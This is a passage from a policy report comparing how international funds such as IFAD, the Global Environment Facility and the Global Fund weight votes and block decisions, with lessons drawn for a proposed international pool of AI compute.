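| Other developing countries (List C) | 33.3% | 36.7% | 37.9% |

The oil exporters (List B) lost almost half their share, mostly to the industrial countries (List A). The other developing countries (List C) gained slightly, because they kept their guaranteed third and could now also earn contribution votes. Lists A and C together had 83% of the votes, enough for a two-thirds majority without any oil exporter. List B was the only list that could not block such a majority alone. IFAD nevertheless maintained in 2005 that all three lists still had to work together on important policies.

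Part of the oil exporters' loss came from unpaid contributions. IFAD gives votes only for money that members have paid, and it removes votes when a member falls two years behind on its promises. If everyone had paid in full, List B would have had 19.1% of the votes in 2005 instead of 17.1%. IFAD's rule would suit a compute pool better than the World Bank's, which gives votes for promised capital, because a state might announce a large data centre to gain votes and then build it late or not at all.

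It is hard to tell whether the reform brought in more money. Judging by the number of new votes, members pledged about $420 million in the fourth replenishment and $466 million in the sixth, an increase of 11% before adjusting for inflation. Some of that increase might have happened under the old rule. The reform did leave developing countries with more influence than they had at similar institutions. In 2005, Lists B and C together held 55% of the votes at IFAD, while developing countries held about 40% at the World Bank's IDA.

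IFAD's members rarely use these votes to settle disputes. In its first 28 years, the Executive Board made every decision by consensus, and the Governing Council, which includes all members, did so with one or two exceptions. The weights matter mainly for quorums, for decisions made by letter between meetings, and for appointing IFAD's president, which requires a secret ballot and two thirds of all votes.

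### The Montreal Protocol's Multilateral Fund

The parties to the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that phases out ozone-depleting chemicals, agreed in 1990 to set up the Multilateral Fund. The fund gives developing countries money to help them comply, which benefits the donors too because they also depend on the ozone layer. A compute pool tied to a global cap on AI development would give states a similar reason to contribute, since they would benefit if other states kept to the cap.

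An Executive Committee of seven developed and seven developing countries decides how to spend the Montreal Protocol fund's money, according to *Dedicated Multilateral Fund*, an Environmental Investigation Agency briefing for negotiators of a plastics treaty. Each group chooses its own members. Africa, Asia and the Pacific, and Latin America and the Caribbean each have two of the developing countries' seats, and the seventh rotates among these regions and Eastern Europe and Central Asia. Each member has one vote, regardless of what its country pays.

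The committee must try to reach consensus first. If that fails, a proposal needs two thirds of the members present and voting, including a majority of the developed countries and a majority of the developing ones. With all 14 members voting, seven from each group, that means ten votes, with at least four from each. Any four members of the same group can therefore block a proposal, as can any five members regardless of group.

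The group test gives more protection when attendance is uneven. Suppose all seven developed countries come to a meeting but only four developing ones do. A two-thirds majority would then take eight votes, so the developed countries would need the support of only one developing country. With the group test, they would need three of the four.

The Environmental Investigation Agency reports that votes at funds of this kind "very rarely take place", though it gives no count for the Multilateral Fund. It still considers the voting rule essential, because members negotiate knowing what would happen if talks failed. Under this rule, donors and recipients both know that neither group can win a vote on its own, so neither can simply wait for one.

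Later funds kept balanced boards but not always the separate majorities. The Green Climate Fund's 24 board seats are split equally between developed and developing countries, and a decision needs four fifths of those voting. Any five members can therefore block a decision, even if most of both groups support it. The Multilateral Fund's rule protects each group as a whole but gives a few dissenters less power. In a compute pool that divided chip-hours several times a year, the Green Climate Fund's rule would let a handful of states hold up every allocation.

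### Votes by use, by payment or by group

Tying votes to use worked at Intelsat because the largest user was also the largest payer. In a compute pool, the United States could supply most of the chips but have few votes because it ran its work in its own data centres. Dependent states could also win votes by running pointless computations if they received chip-hours for free. Intelsat discouraged this by charging for every use, but poor countries might not be able to afford similar charges for compute. Intelsat's rule would work better if several middle-sized economies shared one large cluster and each paid for what it used.

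Giving votes for contributions gives members a reason to contribute. IFAD keeps these votes from crowding out equal votes, as they once did at the IMF, by creating new membership votes every time donors add money. But it counts all the contributions a member has ever made, so money from the 1970s still earns votes today. If a compute pool did this, states would keep votes for long obsolete chips. The pool would have to reduce the votes as the chips aged, or count only recent contributions.

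Voting by group protects a fund's users without requiring anyone to measure their use or needs, but countries' circumstances change. IFAD's original rule gave oil exporters a third of the votes regardless of how much they contributed, and the founding agreement did not let other members reclassify a country without its consent. Chip ownership can shift much faster than oil wealth. A state that joined a compute pool as a dependent member might have large data centres five years later and still vote with the dependent states, unless the treaty regrouped members at each funding round by what they had supplied.

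## 1991 to today: the Global Environment Facility's double majority

The Global Environment Facility (GEF) gives developing countries grants for projects that benefit the global environment, such as protecting forests or cutting carbon emissions. Rich countries supply most of the money. To pass a formal vote of the GEF's Council, a proposal needs the support of 60% of member states, and its supporters must have paid 60% of all contributions. Governments agreed on this double majority in 1994, after developing countries demanded equal votes and donors refused to give up control of their money.

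### A pilot fund at the World Bank

In September 1989, France's finance minister proposed that the World Bank run a new programme for environmental projects, and offered 900 million francs over three years. Germany quickly backed the idea. In November 1990, 27 delegations, nine of them from developing countries, agreed to try it as a three-year pilot with about $1 billion. *Restructuring the Global Environment Facility* (Sjoberg, 1999) recounts that finance ministries dominated the talks and wanted quick decisions and little bureaucracy. The World Bank's Executive Directors, who vote by shareholding, created the pilot by resolution. The Bank managed it with the UN Development Programme and the UN Environment Programme.

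A country that wanted a say in the pilot had to contribute at least SDR 4 million, whether or not it received grants. The founders hoped this would put all members on an equal footing and avoid any suggestion of charity, but the fee probably kept many poor countries out. The pilot had few formal rules. In May 1991 its chairman, Wilfried Thalwitz, told members that a loose structure was appropriate and that governance needed only "fine tuning".

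### Equal votes or votes by contribution

Developing countries soon gained bargaining power. Governments were negotiating treaties on climate change and biodiversity for the 1992 Earth Summit in Rio de Janeiro, and both treaties needed a fund to help poorer countries comply. Forty-one developing countries called in June 1991 for a separate "Green Fund" in which rich and poor countries would have equitable representation. The UN Environment Programme, although a partner in the GEF, outlined a rival fund for the biodiversity treaty, with a board like that of the Montreal Protocol's ozone fund.

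Developing countries wanted the treaties' members to control the money, because each state would have one vote and developing countries would be in the majority. Donors didn't want to be outvoted on how to spend their own contributions, so they offered a reformed GEF instead. In May 1992 the climate negotiators accepted it, but only as an interim arrangement and only if it was restructured and opened to all countries. The biodiversity negotiators set similar conditions two weeks later. Donors therefore had to reform the GEF if they wanted to keep the treaties' money there. Developing countries also had reason to settle, because the other sources of new money that donors had mentioned at Rio never materialized.

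Agreeing on the reform took seven meetings, from Abidjan in December 1992 to Geneva in March 1994. Down To Earth's *Caught in legal limbo* describes a plan from Abidjan that would have required separate simple majorities of developed and developing countries, much like the rule at the Montreal Protocol fund. The plan added a "last resort" vote for disputes over money, and one version would have given donors a veto.

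Sjoberg describes the dispute as a choice between the UN's voting model and that of the World Bank and IMF. Developing countries appealed to democracy and participation, while donors appealed to efficiency. Each side's principles would also have given it more power. Among the agencies that ran the pilot, the two UN agencies often sided with developing countries, and the World Bank was closer to the donors.

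In Geneva, 73 states accepted a founding document called the Instrument, which took effect in July 1994, according to GEF's *Instrument for the Establishment of the Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2011). Donors promised $2 billion for the next three years, twice the size of the pilot. States no longer had to pay to join, and developing countries made up a majority of the members. A proposal must pass two counts, and developing countries had won equal votes in only one of them.

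### How the two counts work

The voting rule appears in paragraph 26 of the Instrument, whose current text is in GEF's *Amendments to Instrument for the Establishment of a Restructured Global Environment Facility* (2023). The Council must first try to reach consensus. If it cannot agree on a matter of substance after "all practicable efforts", any Council member may demand a formal vote. The proposal then has to pass two tests:

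1. The states in favour must make up 60% of all member states, with each state counting once.
2. The states in favour must have paid 60% of the total contributions.

Abstaining counts as voting no, as it does for the IMF's larger majorities. Contributions count cumulatively from the pilot onwards, as they do at IFAD. If a donor with 15% of the total paid nothing while the others added $4.5 billion to an existing $30 billion, its share would fall only to 13%. Cumulative counting protects donors whose budgets vary from year to year, but it also lets a donor stop paying and keep most of its influence for a long time.

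The Council has 32 members, each representing a constituency. Sixteen come from developing countries, 14 from developed countries, and two from central and eastern Europe and the former Soviet Union. Large donors often have a seat to themselves or share one with a few others, while most recipients share a seat with several neighbours.

In a formal vote, Council members cast the votes of the states they represent, and can cast them separately. Australia, New Zealand and South Korea, for example, share a seat. If all three support a proposal, their Council member adds three states to the count of states and everything the three have paid to the count of contributions. If South Korea disagrees, the member can count South Korea's vote and contributions against the proposal and those of the other two in favour. An IMF Director would have to cast all the votes the same way.

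Two thirds of the Council's members must be present for it to make decisions, so any 11 could prevent a decision by staying away. Developed and developing countries each have enough seats to do this. Each constituency must also agree on its Council member. Under the rules of procedure (GEF 2024), states that cannot reach consensus on an appointment apply the same principles as the Council, unless they have chosen another method. If they remain deadlocked, the current member stays on, or the seat remains empty if nobody is available to fill it.

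### Who could block a decision

The GEF has 186 member states. A proposal needs the votes of 112 of them, so any 75 can block it. Most members are developing countries, which together can easily block a proposal and could also reach 112 without any donor. They have very little weight in the second count, which is by contribution.

The table shows how this works in a simplified GEF in which 36 donors have paid 98% of the money and 150 recipients have paid 2%. These numbers are illustrative.

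| States in favour | Share of states | Share of contributions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 150 recipients | 81% | 2% | Fails |
| All 36 donors | 19% | 98% | Fails |
| All donors and 75 recipients | 59.7% | At least 98% | Fails |
| All donors and 76 recipients | 60.2% | At least 98% | Passes |
| All recipients and donors that paid 58% of the total | More than 81% | 60% | Passes |

If all the donors voted for a proposal, they would still need about half the recipients to vote with them. A proposal backed by every recipient would also need the votes of donors that have paid well over half the money, which might be only a handful of countries.

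Donors can block a proposal on the second count if together they have made more than 40% of all contributions. The pilot raised about $1 billion, and the eight funding rounds from 1994 to 2022 raised about $29 billion. These totals use Sjoberg's figures for the early years and those in Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Eighth GEF Assembly and 71st Meeting of the GEF Council* (2026) for the later ones. (The Bulletin labels the second round, worth $2.75 billion, as the first, and lists $3.13 billion twice.) A blocking group would need to have paid about $12 billion, or somewhat less, because the totals can include money left over from earlier rounds.

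Japan, the United States and Germany have been the GEF's largest donors. Together they have probably paid a little over 40% of the total, so the three could block a proposal, but any two would need support from other donors such as Britain or France. No country can block a proposal alone, whereas the United States can veto quota changes at the IMF.

An advantage of this rule over IFAD's original voting blocs and the two groups at the Montreal Protocol fund is that nobody has to decide whether a country is a donor or a recipient before counting its votes. A recipient that becomes richer and starts to pay automatically gains weight in the second count and keeps its equal vote in the first. Uzbekistan, which receives GEF grants, pledged money in October 2026, according to GEF's *UN Biodiversity Conference gets finance boost for action on nature*. The added influence may be tiny, but Uzbekistan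 doesn't need to change groups to get it.

### A rule that nobody uses

The Council appears never to have held a formal vote. The GEF Independent Evaluation Office's *Global Environment Facility Fund (GEF)* describes all the Council's decisions as made by consensus. The Council would also have to publish each country's vote in the meeting summary, so a formal vote would be hard to overlook.

The procedure discourages votes. A motion has to be distributed in writing, and the Council can vote on it only at its next meeting. A member that demanded a vote in June 2026 would have had to wait until late January 2027, which would have left plenty of time to negotiate. A secretary would then call the roll of Council members, and each would announce how every state in the constituency was voting. A compute pool could not wait months to settle a dispute over chip-hours, because most of the disputed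 hours would have passed before the vote.

For urgent business between meetings, the chief executive can send members a proposal and give them at least two weeks to object. A single objection puts it on the next meeting's agenda. If the proposal involves money, two thirds of the members must also reply.

The GEF sometimes treats a decision as reached by consensus even when a member objects. In June 2026 the Council approved 16 projects worth $141.4 million in total, although the United States declined to support seven of them, as GEF (2026) records in footnotes to the decision. It opposed projects in Sudan and Eritrea over those governments' human rights records, and a third in Zimbabwe because of US policy towards that country. It withheld support from the other four, including projects in Niue and Togo, citing its "America First" foreign policy. It also stayed out of the consensus on the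 evaluation office's budget, which the Council approved as well. The United States did not force a vote on any of these decisions.

One explanation for the lack of votes is that donors and recipients can block each other, as at the Montreal Protocol fund, and so have to bargain. The American footnotes fit this explanation. The United States could have demanded a vote on the seven projects, but it would have needed the support of other large donors to win, and it apparently preferred to record its objections.

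The absence of votes at the GEF is weak evidence that its particular rule produces compromise, because organisations with very different rules also avoid voting. Lockwood Payton (2010) points out that almost all international organisations have formal voting rules, yet many often decide without using them. The IMF, for example, rarely votes even though its largest members could usually win.

### What donors settle before the Council meets

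The other explanation is that donors make the most important decisions earlier, during replenishment talks. The GEF has to raise new money every four years, and its paper on the ninth round describes the talks as a chance for contributors to deliberate on strategy and priorities as well (GEF, 2025).

Some representatives of non-donor countries also attend the donors' meetings. At the third meeting of the ninth round, in Bonn in January 2026, they represented countries in Africa, Asia, Eastern Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean, and small island states, according to GEF's *Summary of the Co-Chairs* (2026). But these few representatives spoke for well over a hundred countries, while each donor could speak for itself and decide how much to pay. In its report on the meeting, GEF credits donor governments with finding "significant common ground" on programmes and policies.

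The talks cover much more than the size of the fund. A draft that GEF (2025) prepared for the Bonn meeting lists three documents for participants to agree on and send to the Council:

- a plan for what the money will pay for over four years
- recommendations for changing the GEF's policies
- a draft resolution for the World Bank, which holds the money as trustee

The Council considered the final package on the first day of its June 2026 meeting. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin reports that several members were disappointed that the fund would be smaller than before. The Council still endorsed the plan, the recommendations and the draft resolution in one decision, then asked the World Bank's Executive Directors to adopt the resolution. Donors hold most of the votes on that board, so recipients' equal votes on the Council don't help them at this stage.

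Recipients could have rejected the package, since 75 states are enough to block it. But they would have risked delaying or losing the money, and no vote could have made donors pay more. Poor countries have the same weakness at the World Bank's IDA, and a double majority does not remove it.

The Council still had some influence over other decisions at that meeting. Members objected that a plan for choosing new agencies to run projects relied too heavily on organisations already approved by two climate funds. The secretariat revised the plan after informal talks, and the Council adopted the new version. Members also added to the GEF's budget a request to cut travel costs. So the first explanation seems right for projects and procedures, where both sides can bargain on the Council. The second better explains how the GEF sets its main priorities and four-year budget.

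Contributors to a compute pool could use talks on replacing its chips in the same way. If they had already agreed on the allocation formula as a condition of supplying chips, a blocking vote on the pool's council would protect dependent states less. The treaty could reduce this problem by giving dependent states votes in the funding talks, or by barring contributors from attaching conditions on certain subjects, such as suspensions.

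### The 2026 replenishment and the unchanged voting rule

Negotiations for the ninth replenishment lasted 18 months. By the June 2026 meeting, donors had pledged $3.9 billion for the four years from July 2026. Later pledges from countries including Spain and Uzbekistan raised the total to nearly $4.4 billion in October. In November, Denmark promised 800 million kroner and South Korea SDR 4.5 million, and the GEF put the total at over $4.5 billion. This is about 15% less than the $5.33 billion pledged in the previous round.

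The package includes spending targets set in the replenishment talks. The GEF aims to direct 35% of the money to the least developed countries and small island states, direct 20% to Indigenous peoples and local communities, and use 25% to attract private investment. These targets matter more to recipients than most of the Council's decisions on individual projects.

None of the Council's June 2026 decisions changed the voting rule, but the Council's procedures had changed in smaller ways earlier. Since 2024 the elected co-chair, who leads meetings with the chief executive, has served a one-year term without a vote, and the co-chair's deputy takes over the constituency's seat. The post alternates between recipients and non-recipients. In June 2026 the Council extended the term of its Australian co-chair, Richard Bontjer, until the next meeting. A new working group will examine the GEF's structure,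 oversight and donor base, which could lead to larger changes.

Changing the double majority would be much harder than passing a decision under it. The Council would first have to recommend an amendment. The Assembly, in which all 186 states meet every four years, would then have to approve it by consensus, and the Instrument provides no vote if consensus fails. The World Bank and the two UN agencies would also have to adopt it. Less contentious amendments have passed under this procedure. The Assembly approved changes in 2002, 2006 and 2010, although the 2006 changes took more than a year to come into force. In 2023 the Assembly added support for a new high seas treaty to the GEF's tasks.

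This procedure would protect a compute pool well against a majority that wanted to rewrite the treaty to its own advantage. But it could also leave the pool stuck with its original rules after the distribution of chips had changed completely. The GEF avoids part of this problem because new contributions change the voting weights without an amendment.

### From choosing projects to an allocation formula

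In the GEF's early years, governments and agencies proposed projects, and the Council approved them in batches. The GEF did not set aside a fixed amount for each country, so a country could not know in advance how much it would receive. Governments that were good at preparing proposals had an advantage.

During the talks on the third replenishment, which ended in 2002, the United States pressed for a formula that would base grants partly on how well countries governed themselves and used the money. Many developing countries objected to having their policies graded. The idea passed from the talks to the Council, which worked out the details and adopted the Resource Allocation Framework (RAF) in 2005. The Council began using the RAF for biodiversity and climate projects in 2006. In 2010 it replaced the RAF with the System for Transparent Allocation of Resources (STAR), which also covers land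 degradation.

STAR calculates a score for each country in each of the three areas by multiplying three indices:

- The global benefits index measures how much the world could gain from projects in the country. In biodiversity, for example, a country with many threatened species scores higher.
- The country performance index measures the quality of the country's policies and institutions and its record with earlier projects.
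- The GDP index increases the scores of poorer countries.

Each index has an exponent that determines how much it affects the result. A country's share of the money for an area is its score divided by the sum of all countries' scores, subject to minimum and maximum amounts. Suppose the GEF had $600 million for biodiversity. A country with 2% of the total score would be entitled to $12 million. A country with 8% would be entitled to $48 million, but a 5% maximum would reduce this to $30 million.

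Council members now argue about the formula instead of each country's share. For the period that began in July 2026, the Council lowered the ceiling to 5%, increased the weight of the GDP index and added a measure of how quickly countries spend their grants. The secretariat estimated that about 43% of STAR money would now go to the least developed countries and small island states. One member objected that the replenishment talks had agreed on 35%. Others complained that GDP does not capture exposure to storms or economic shocks, so a small island could lose money as its income rose even if it remained just as vulnerable. The secretariat defended its proposal by citing the outcome of the replenishment talks. The Council approved it after asking for a midterm review and a full review before the next replenishment.

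A formula for allocating compute would raise similar disputes. Rewarding efficient use of chips would favour countries that already had engineers and reliable electricity, while giving more weight to poverty might leave some chip-hours unused. Members would have to vote on these weights, and a small change in an exponent could affect a state that depends on the pool more than many votes on individual allocations would.

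STAR also covers less than half of the GEF's money. By mid-2024, countries had moved a net $66 million, or 3% of all STAR allocations, between the formula's three areas, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *69th Meeting of the GEF Council* (2025). The allocations therefore totalled about $2.2 billion, roughly two fifths of the eighth replenishment. The rest went to work outside the formula, such as projects on chemicals and shared rivers and seas, and programmes involving many countries. In June 2026, Council members asked for an analysis of why the formula's share had declined over recent replenishments.

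Even where the formula applies, a government has to propose a project and the Council has to approve it before the country receives any money. If at least four Council members think a project breaks the GEF's rules, they can demand that the full Council review it before it goes ahead. Eritrea's project in June 2026 concerned land degradation, one of the areas under the formula, but the United States still opposed it because of how Eritrea's government behaves. If a compute pool required its council to approve each use of the chips, a dependent state could have a guaranteed share and still need political support every time it wanted to use that share.

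## 2002 to today: the Global Fund's board of donors and recipients

The Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria began work in 2002 and pays for prevention and treatment in poorer countries. Its board has 20 votes, ten for donors and ten for "implementers", the governments and groups that carry out the programmes or depend on them. Both sides include members that are not states. Companies and private foundations vote with the donors, while charities and people affected by the diseases vote with the implementers. If the board cannot reach consensus, a proposal needs two thirds of the votes on each side, so four members of either side can block it.

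### Why charities, companies and patients have votes

In April 2001, UN Secretary-General Kofi Annan called for a global fund against AIDS. By then, drugs that kept people with HIV alive were common in rich countries, but few Africans could afford them. Charities and patients' groups had campaigned for cheaper drugs and were already treating people in places that public health services did not reach.

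Rivers (2014), in *Options for Reforming the Global Fund Board*, calls giving such groups full votes innovative for its time. Rivers founded Aidspan, a Nairobi organisation that monitors the fund, and attended the fund's board meetings for a decade. Rivers writes that the fund at first needed the two-group rule to make everyone accept that rich governments could not push through whatever they wanted. The Developing Country NGO Delegation's *The Global Fund Board* similarly describes the aim as equality between those who pay and those who run the programmes.

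The fund also needs these members' money and work. Private donors pledged a record $1.34 billion in the latest funding round, just over a tenth of the total. Only 57% of the money for Africa in 2023 to 2025 goes through public financial systems, so charities and international organisations handle much of the rest. Groups of people living with HIV can reach patients who avoid public clinics because their governments treat them as criminals.

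A compute pool would have a stronger reason than the Global Fund to include companies, because they own most of the world's AI chips. Its founders would have to decide whether companies that own chips should vote with the contributors, and whether hospitals and universities that use the chips should vote with the dependent states. Some proposals for sharing compute draw on Gavi, the vaccine alliance, whose board also mixes governments with private members.

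### Who sits on the board

The table shows the 20 voting seats in December 2026, as listed in the Global Fund's *Members*.

| Donor group | Implementer group |
|---|---|
| Canada, Switzerland and Australia | Eastern and Southern Africa |
| European Commission, Belgium, Italy, Portugal and Spain | West and Central Africa |
| France | Eastern Mediterranean |
| Germany | Eastern Europe and Central Asia |
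| Japan and South Korea | Latin America and the Caribbean |
| Point Seven, which includes Sweden and Denmark | South East Asia |
| United Kingdom | Western Pacific |
| United States | Charities from developing countries |
| Private foundations | Charities from developed countries |
| Private sector | Communities affected by the diseases |

Implementers hold ten of the 20 votes, but only seven of those belong to the regions that receive grants, and one belongs to charities from rich countries. Regions don't have to send a government official. Nigeria's health minister represents West and Central Africa, but an independent consultant represents Latin America and the Caribbean, and the health manager of a theatre company represents the Western Pacific.

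Another eight members attend without a vote. They are the chair, the vice-chair, the fund's executive director, and representatives of the World Health Organization, UNAIDS, the World Bank, a group of disease partnerships, and smaller donor governments. The chair and vice-chair posts alternate between the two voting groups every three years. Erna Solberg, a former prime minister of Norway, became chair in October 2026, and Javier Hourcade Bellocq, who previously represented affected communities on the board, became vice-chair. Together they can make urgent decisions between meetings, and the chair decides if they disagree.

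### Two thirds of each group

The Global Fund's bylaws require members to make every practical effort to reach consensus before anyone can call for a vote (Global Fund, 2022). A proposal then needs two thirds of the members present in each group, which means seven out of ten if everyone attends. Abstaining has the same effect as voting no. The Montreal Protocol fund also counts its two groups separately, but requires only a simple majority in each, plus two thirds overall.

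The result depends on both the number of opponents and how they are divided between the two groups. A proposal with 14 votes passes if seven come from each group, even though six members oppose it, but a proposal with 16 votes fails if all four opponents belong to the same group.

The seven regional members can win a vote in the implementer group without the charities and communities, whose three votes are one short of a veto. The eight donor governments can likewise outvote the two private members, which would need two governments to join them to block a decision. Non-state members can therefore decide a close vote, but they cannot block a decision on their own.

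Fewer votes are needed when members are absent. The board can meet with six members from each group, and four votes from each are then enough to pass a proposal. Eight of the 20 members could therefore decide for the whole fund. However, one more member from either group could block the proposal by attending and voting no, because four votes out of seven fall short of two thirds.

The board can also pass a proposal without a vote, unless four members of either group object. A decision not to fund something is harder to block, because four members of each group must object. Four implementers can therefore stop a new policy by themselves, but they need four donors to join them to stop a decision not to fund something. A compute pool could reverse this default, so that a dependent state kept its share of compute unless both groups agreed to cut it.

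For one decision, the board has agreed in advance to give up the two-group test if it reaches deadlock. Global Fund (2026) describes how members choose the executive director. They rank the finalists in rounds, giving five points to their first choice, three to their second and one to their third, and drop the lowest scorer each time. They then vote yes or no on the one who remains. If that candidate fails to win two thirds of each group, the board lowers the threshold in steps:

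1. two thirds of the whole board, with more than half of each group
2. two thirds of the whole board, regardless of group
3. more than half of the whole board

At the last step, ten donors and one implementer could appoint the director. The board chose Mark Dybul in October 2026 (Global Fund, 2026). This procedure would suit a compute pool choosing someone to run its data centres, because leaving the post empty could be worse than a disputed choice. It would be dangerous for suspensions, since a group that wanted to expel a member could refuse to compromise and wait for the threshold to fall.

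### One count instead of two

Rivers reports that delegations have sometimes threatened to organise a blocking minority, which has irritated other members. None of the six comparable organisations Rivers examined had a rule this restrictive. In 2014 Rivers proposed that two thirds of the whole board should be enough, arguing that everyone now accepted that donors could not dictate decisions.

The change would have left the implementers with much less power. Blocking a proposal would have taken seven members instead of four, and the ten donors could have passed one with the support of only four implementers. The existing rule may also be why donors accepted that they could not dictate decisions, since it prevented them from doing so. The board has kept the existing rule.

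Governments set up the Green Climate Fund in 2010 to pay for climate projects in developing countries. Its evenly divided board counts all members' votes together, and companies and charities attend only as observers. For years the board had no voting procedure, so any member could hold up a decision. In July 2018 it ended a meeting without approving any new projects, and the executive director resigned. A year later the board agreed that four fifths of the members voting could pass a decision if efforts to reach consensus failed.

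Five opponents can block a proposal at the Green Climate Fund, whereas the Global Fund's smaller board can overrule six if they are split evenly between its donor and recipient groups. The Global Fund's rule therefore makes it easier to pass a proposal when the objections are scattered. The Green Climate Fund's experience before 2019 also suggests that if a compute pool relies on consensus alone, its members might find out only in a crisis that they have no way to decide.

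### How donors earn their seats

The eight donor governments' seats depend on money. Under the Global Fund's *Donor Group revised process for public donor seat allocation* (2018), donors share out the seats every three years in four steps:

1. They calculate each constituency's share of contributions. The current funding round counts for 50%, the three years before it for 30%, and the three years before that for 20%. Money that a donor has promised but not yet paid counts at 80% of its value.
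2. Any constituency with at least 12.5%, an eighth of the total, gets a seat.
3. They divide the remaining constituencies' combined share by the number of seats left. The result is the new threshold, and they repeat this step until the seats run out.
4. Constituencies with less than 6% do not qualify. If this leaves a seat empty, it goes to the one closest to 6%, or the donors regroup.

Suppose one donor has 33% and nobody else reaches 12.5%. The others have 67% between them and seven seats to fill, so the threshold falls to 9.57%. If three constituencies pass it with 32% between them, four seats remain for the last 35%, and the threshold falls again to 8.75%. Giving more can get a donor onto the board, but the donor with 33% has only one vote, the same as a donor with 9%.

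Contributions also count for less as they age, unlike at the GEF and IFAD. If a donor that has paid 20% of the total in every round stops, and others make up the difference, its weighted share drops to 10% at the next allocation of seats and 4% at the one after, too little to qualify. A compute pool could use the same weighting to discount ageing chips.

New donors start without a vote. A government that pledges at least $10 million can join the non-voting constituency of smaller donors, which Qatar currently represents. It can move to a voting constituency at any time if that group agrees to take it. It gains the right to join one after giving or pledging $200 million over two consecutive rounds, including at least $50 million in the first. If the donors cannot agree on which one, it goes to the constituency with the smallest share. New donors must also sign a declaration of support for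 the fund's principles, which the donors did not ask of the implementers.

South Korea became a voting donor in 2026 by joining Japan's seat on the Global Fund's board. The Fund's *Constituencies* listed Japan alone in that seat in January. The two countries now share its one vote, so the balance between donors and recipients stayed the same.

The bylaws allocate implementer seats by region instead, with one for each of the World Health Organization's six regions and a second for Africa. The number of seats does not change with a region's population, disease burden or grants. No government can belong to both the donor and implementer groups, which becomes awkward when a recipient starts to donate. Rivers anticipated this problem for China, India and Russia in 2014. IFAD had the same problem with its fixed categories, and the GEF avoids it by counting both contributions and membership for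 every state.

### Two seats for 47 countries

Sub-Saharan African governments want at least one more vote. *It is time to increase Africa's governmental representation on the governing board* (Nalugala, Kakoma and colleagues, 2025) reports that the region has 47 countries and receives 71% of the fund's allocations but holds 10% of its votes. These countries account for 95% of the world's malaria deaths, 60% of its HIV deaths and 33% of its tuberculosis deaths. If the seven regional seats matched each region's share of allocations, sub-Saharan Africa would have five.

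The African Constituency Bureau, which supports both African delegations, argues that one person cannot speak for so many different countries. It counts 22 countries represented by the eastern and southern seat and 24 by the other African seat. South Africa and South Sudan share a vote, although income per person in South Sudan is about a sixth of South Africa's. When the board discusses the market for medicines, South Africa wants help to produce its own. South Sudan is still trying to convince the fund that its health ministry can manage grants, which only UN agencies had done there. A GEF Council member could cast the two countries' votes separately, but a Global Fund board member has only one vote.

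African governments raised the issue in 2014, and other members asked for more evidence. The governments tried again between October 2023 and July 2024, but the proposal never reached the board's formal agenda. Nalugala and colleagues report several objections. Many members did not want to change the board so close to a funding round, and donors and civil society worried about the board's "balance". Some said that African delegations should make better use of the seats they had, perhaps with more support from the Bureau.

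Critics also argue that charities and communities already speak for Africans. The Bureau replies that these groups cannot represent governments, which make health laws and must take over the programmes when grants end. Others count the Eastern Mediterranean seat as partly African because it covers North Africa, but the Bureau points out that North Africa has a different pattern of disease and shares that seat with the Middle East.

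Better support and another seat are compatible, as Nalugala and colleagues argue. They suspect that donors want to keep control of the money and that international charities have a stake in who receives it. But African influence depends on more than seats. Nyobe (2026), in *African representation in the Global Fund Strategy Committee*, considers that committee the most important place for African influence and credits two African experts with shifting policies there.

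The two-group rule makes the balance of seats less of a concern. If the implementers had 11 seats instead of ten, they would still need seven of the ten donors to pass anything, and four donors could still block them. Within the implementer group, a proposal would need eight of the 11 votes, so four members could still stop it. Three African members voting together would need only one ally to block a proposal, while the current two need two allies. The charities and communities would remain one vote short of a veto. The new seat would therefore give Africa more influence and more time to speak without taking a veto from anyone else.

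A better objection is that board meetings are already large. Rivers found that up to 150 people could be in the room, and that members often waited half an hour to speak, by which time the discussion had moved on. If donors demanded an extra seat in return, the board would grow by two. The board could instead take a seat from another region or a charity, but whoever lost the seat would have strong reason to oppose the change.

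The request remains unresolved. In July 2026, some implementing countries called for a wider review of the board's membership, according to the Developing Country NGO Delegation's *Key Outcomes from the 55 Global Fund Board Meeting* (2026). The Global Fund's *Decision Points for the 55th Board Meeting* (2026) lists four decisions from that meeting, none about seats. In December the region still had two seats. The board can amend its bylaws at any time to add a seat, but four donors could block the amendment.

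Members of a compute pool would face the same dispute if they gave each region a fixed number of seats. The countries that relied most on the pool might all come from one or two regions, and they would need the consent of better-represented members to change the allocation of seats.

### A formula for need, and votes on the total

African countries receive most of the money despite having few votes because the fund uses an allocation formula. In the fund's early years, countries competed for grants by submitting proposals. Since 2014, the fund has told each eligible country how much it can expect over three years.

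The calculation first divides the available money among the three diseases. For each disease, a country's score is a measure of its burden, such as the number of people living with HIV, multiplied by a factor that falls as national income per person rises. As at the GEF, each country's initial share is proportional to its score. Suppose two countries each have 200,000 people living with HIV, but the poorer one has an income factor of 1 and the richer one 0.5. The poorer country's initial share of the HIV money would be twice as large. Unlike the GEF's formula, this basic calculation does not include a rating of a country's policies and institutions.

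Staff then adjust the results for circumstances that the formula misses. For 2026 to 2028, the board let them move up to 2% of the money. They moved about 1%, or roughly $108 million, to fill the most serious gaps in malaria programmes, according to the Global Fund's *Report of the 54th Board Meeting* (2026). They did not move more because HIV and tuberculosis programmes were also short of money.

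A country still has to apply for its allocation. An independent panel of experts reviews its plans before the board approves the funding. This gives the board less room for political bargaining over each country, though the board can still refuse.

The board now takes most of its important votes before the formula runs. In February 2026 it approved the total for countries and the amount to set aside for "catalytic investments", which pay for work across several countries or for needs that national grants tend to miss. It also chose to promise slightly more than it expected to have. Djoko Kamgain (2026) reports in *Global Fund Board’s 54th Meeting* that the board added $263 million to a baseline of $10.520 billion, raising the total for countries to $10.783 billion. The extra 2.5% helps keep money from sitting idle when some countries spend less than planned. A compute pool could overbook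 its chips in the same way, but if every member then used its full share, some would have to wait.

The United States cast the only vote against the catalytic investments, which passed. Djoko Kamgain suggests that it objected to funding for advocacy and human rights work. The United States can block some IMF decisions by itself, but on this board it would have needed three other donors to join it. The vote also shows that the Global Fund's members use their voting rule, whereas the GEF's Council avoids formal votes. Still, the fund's members try to settle most disagreements before a vote. According to GFAN (2025), a guide by a network of advocates for the fund, delegations exchange written positions ahead of a meeting and negotiate changes to the draft decisions.

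### What half the votes could do about the cuts

In 2025 the fund faced a sudden shortage of money as donors cut or delayed their aid. It had allocated $13.1 billion to countries for 2023 to 2025. In May it began a review that took about $1.4 billion from their budgets while programmes were already running.

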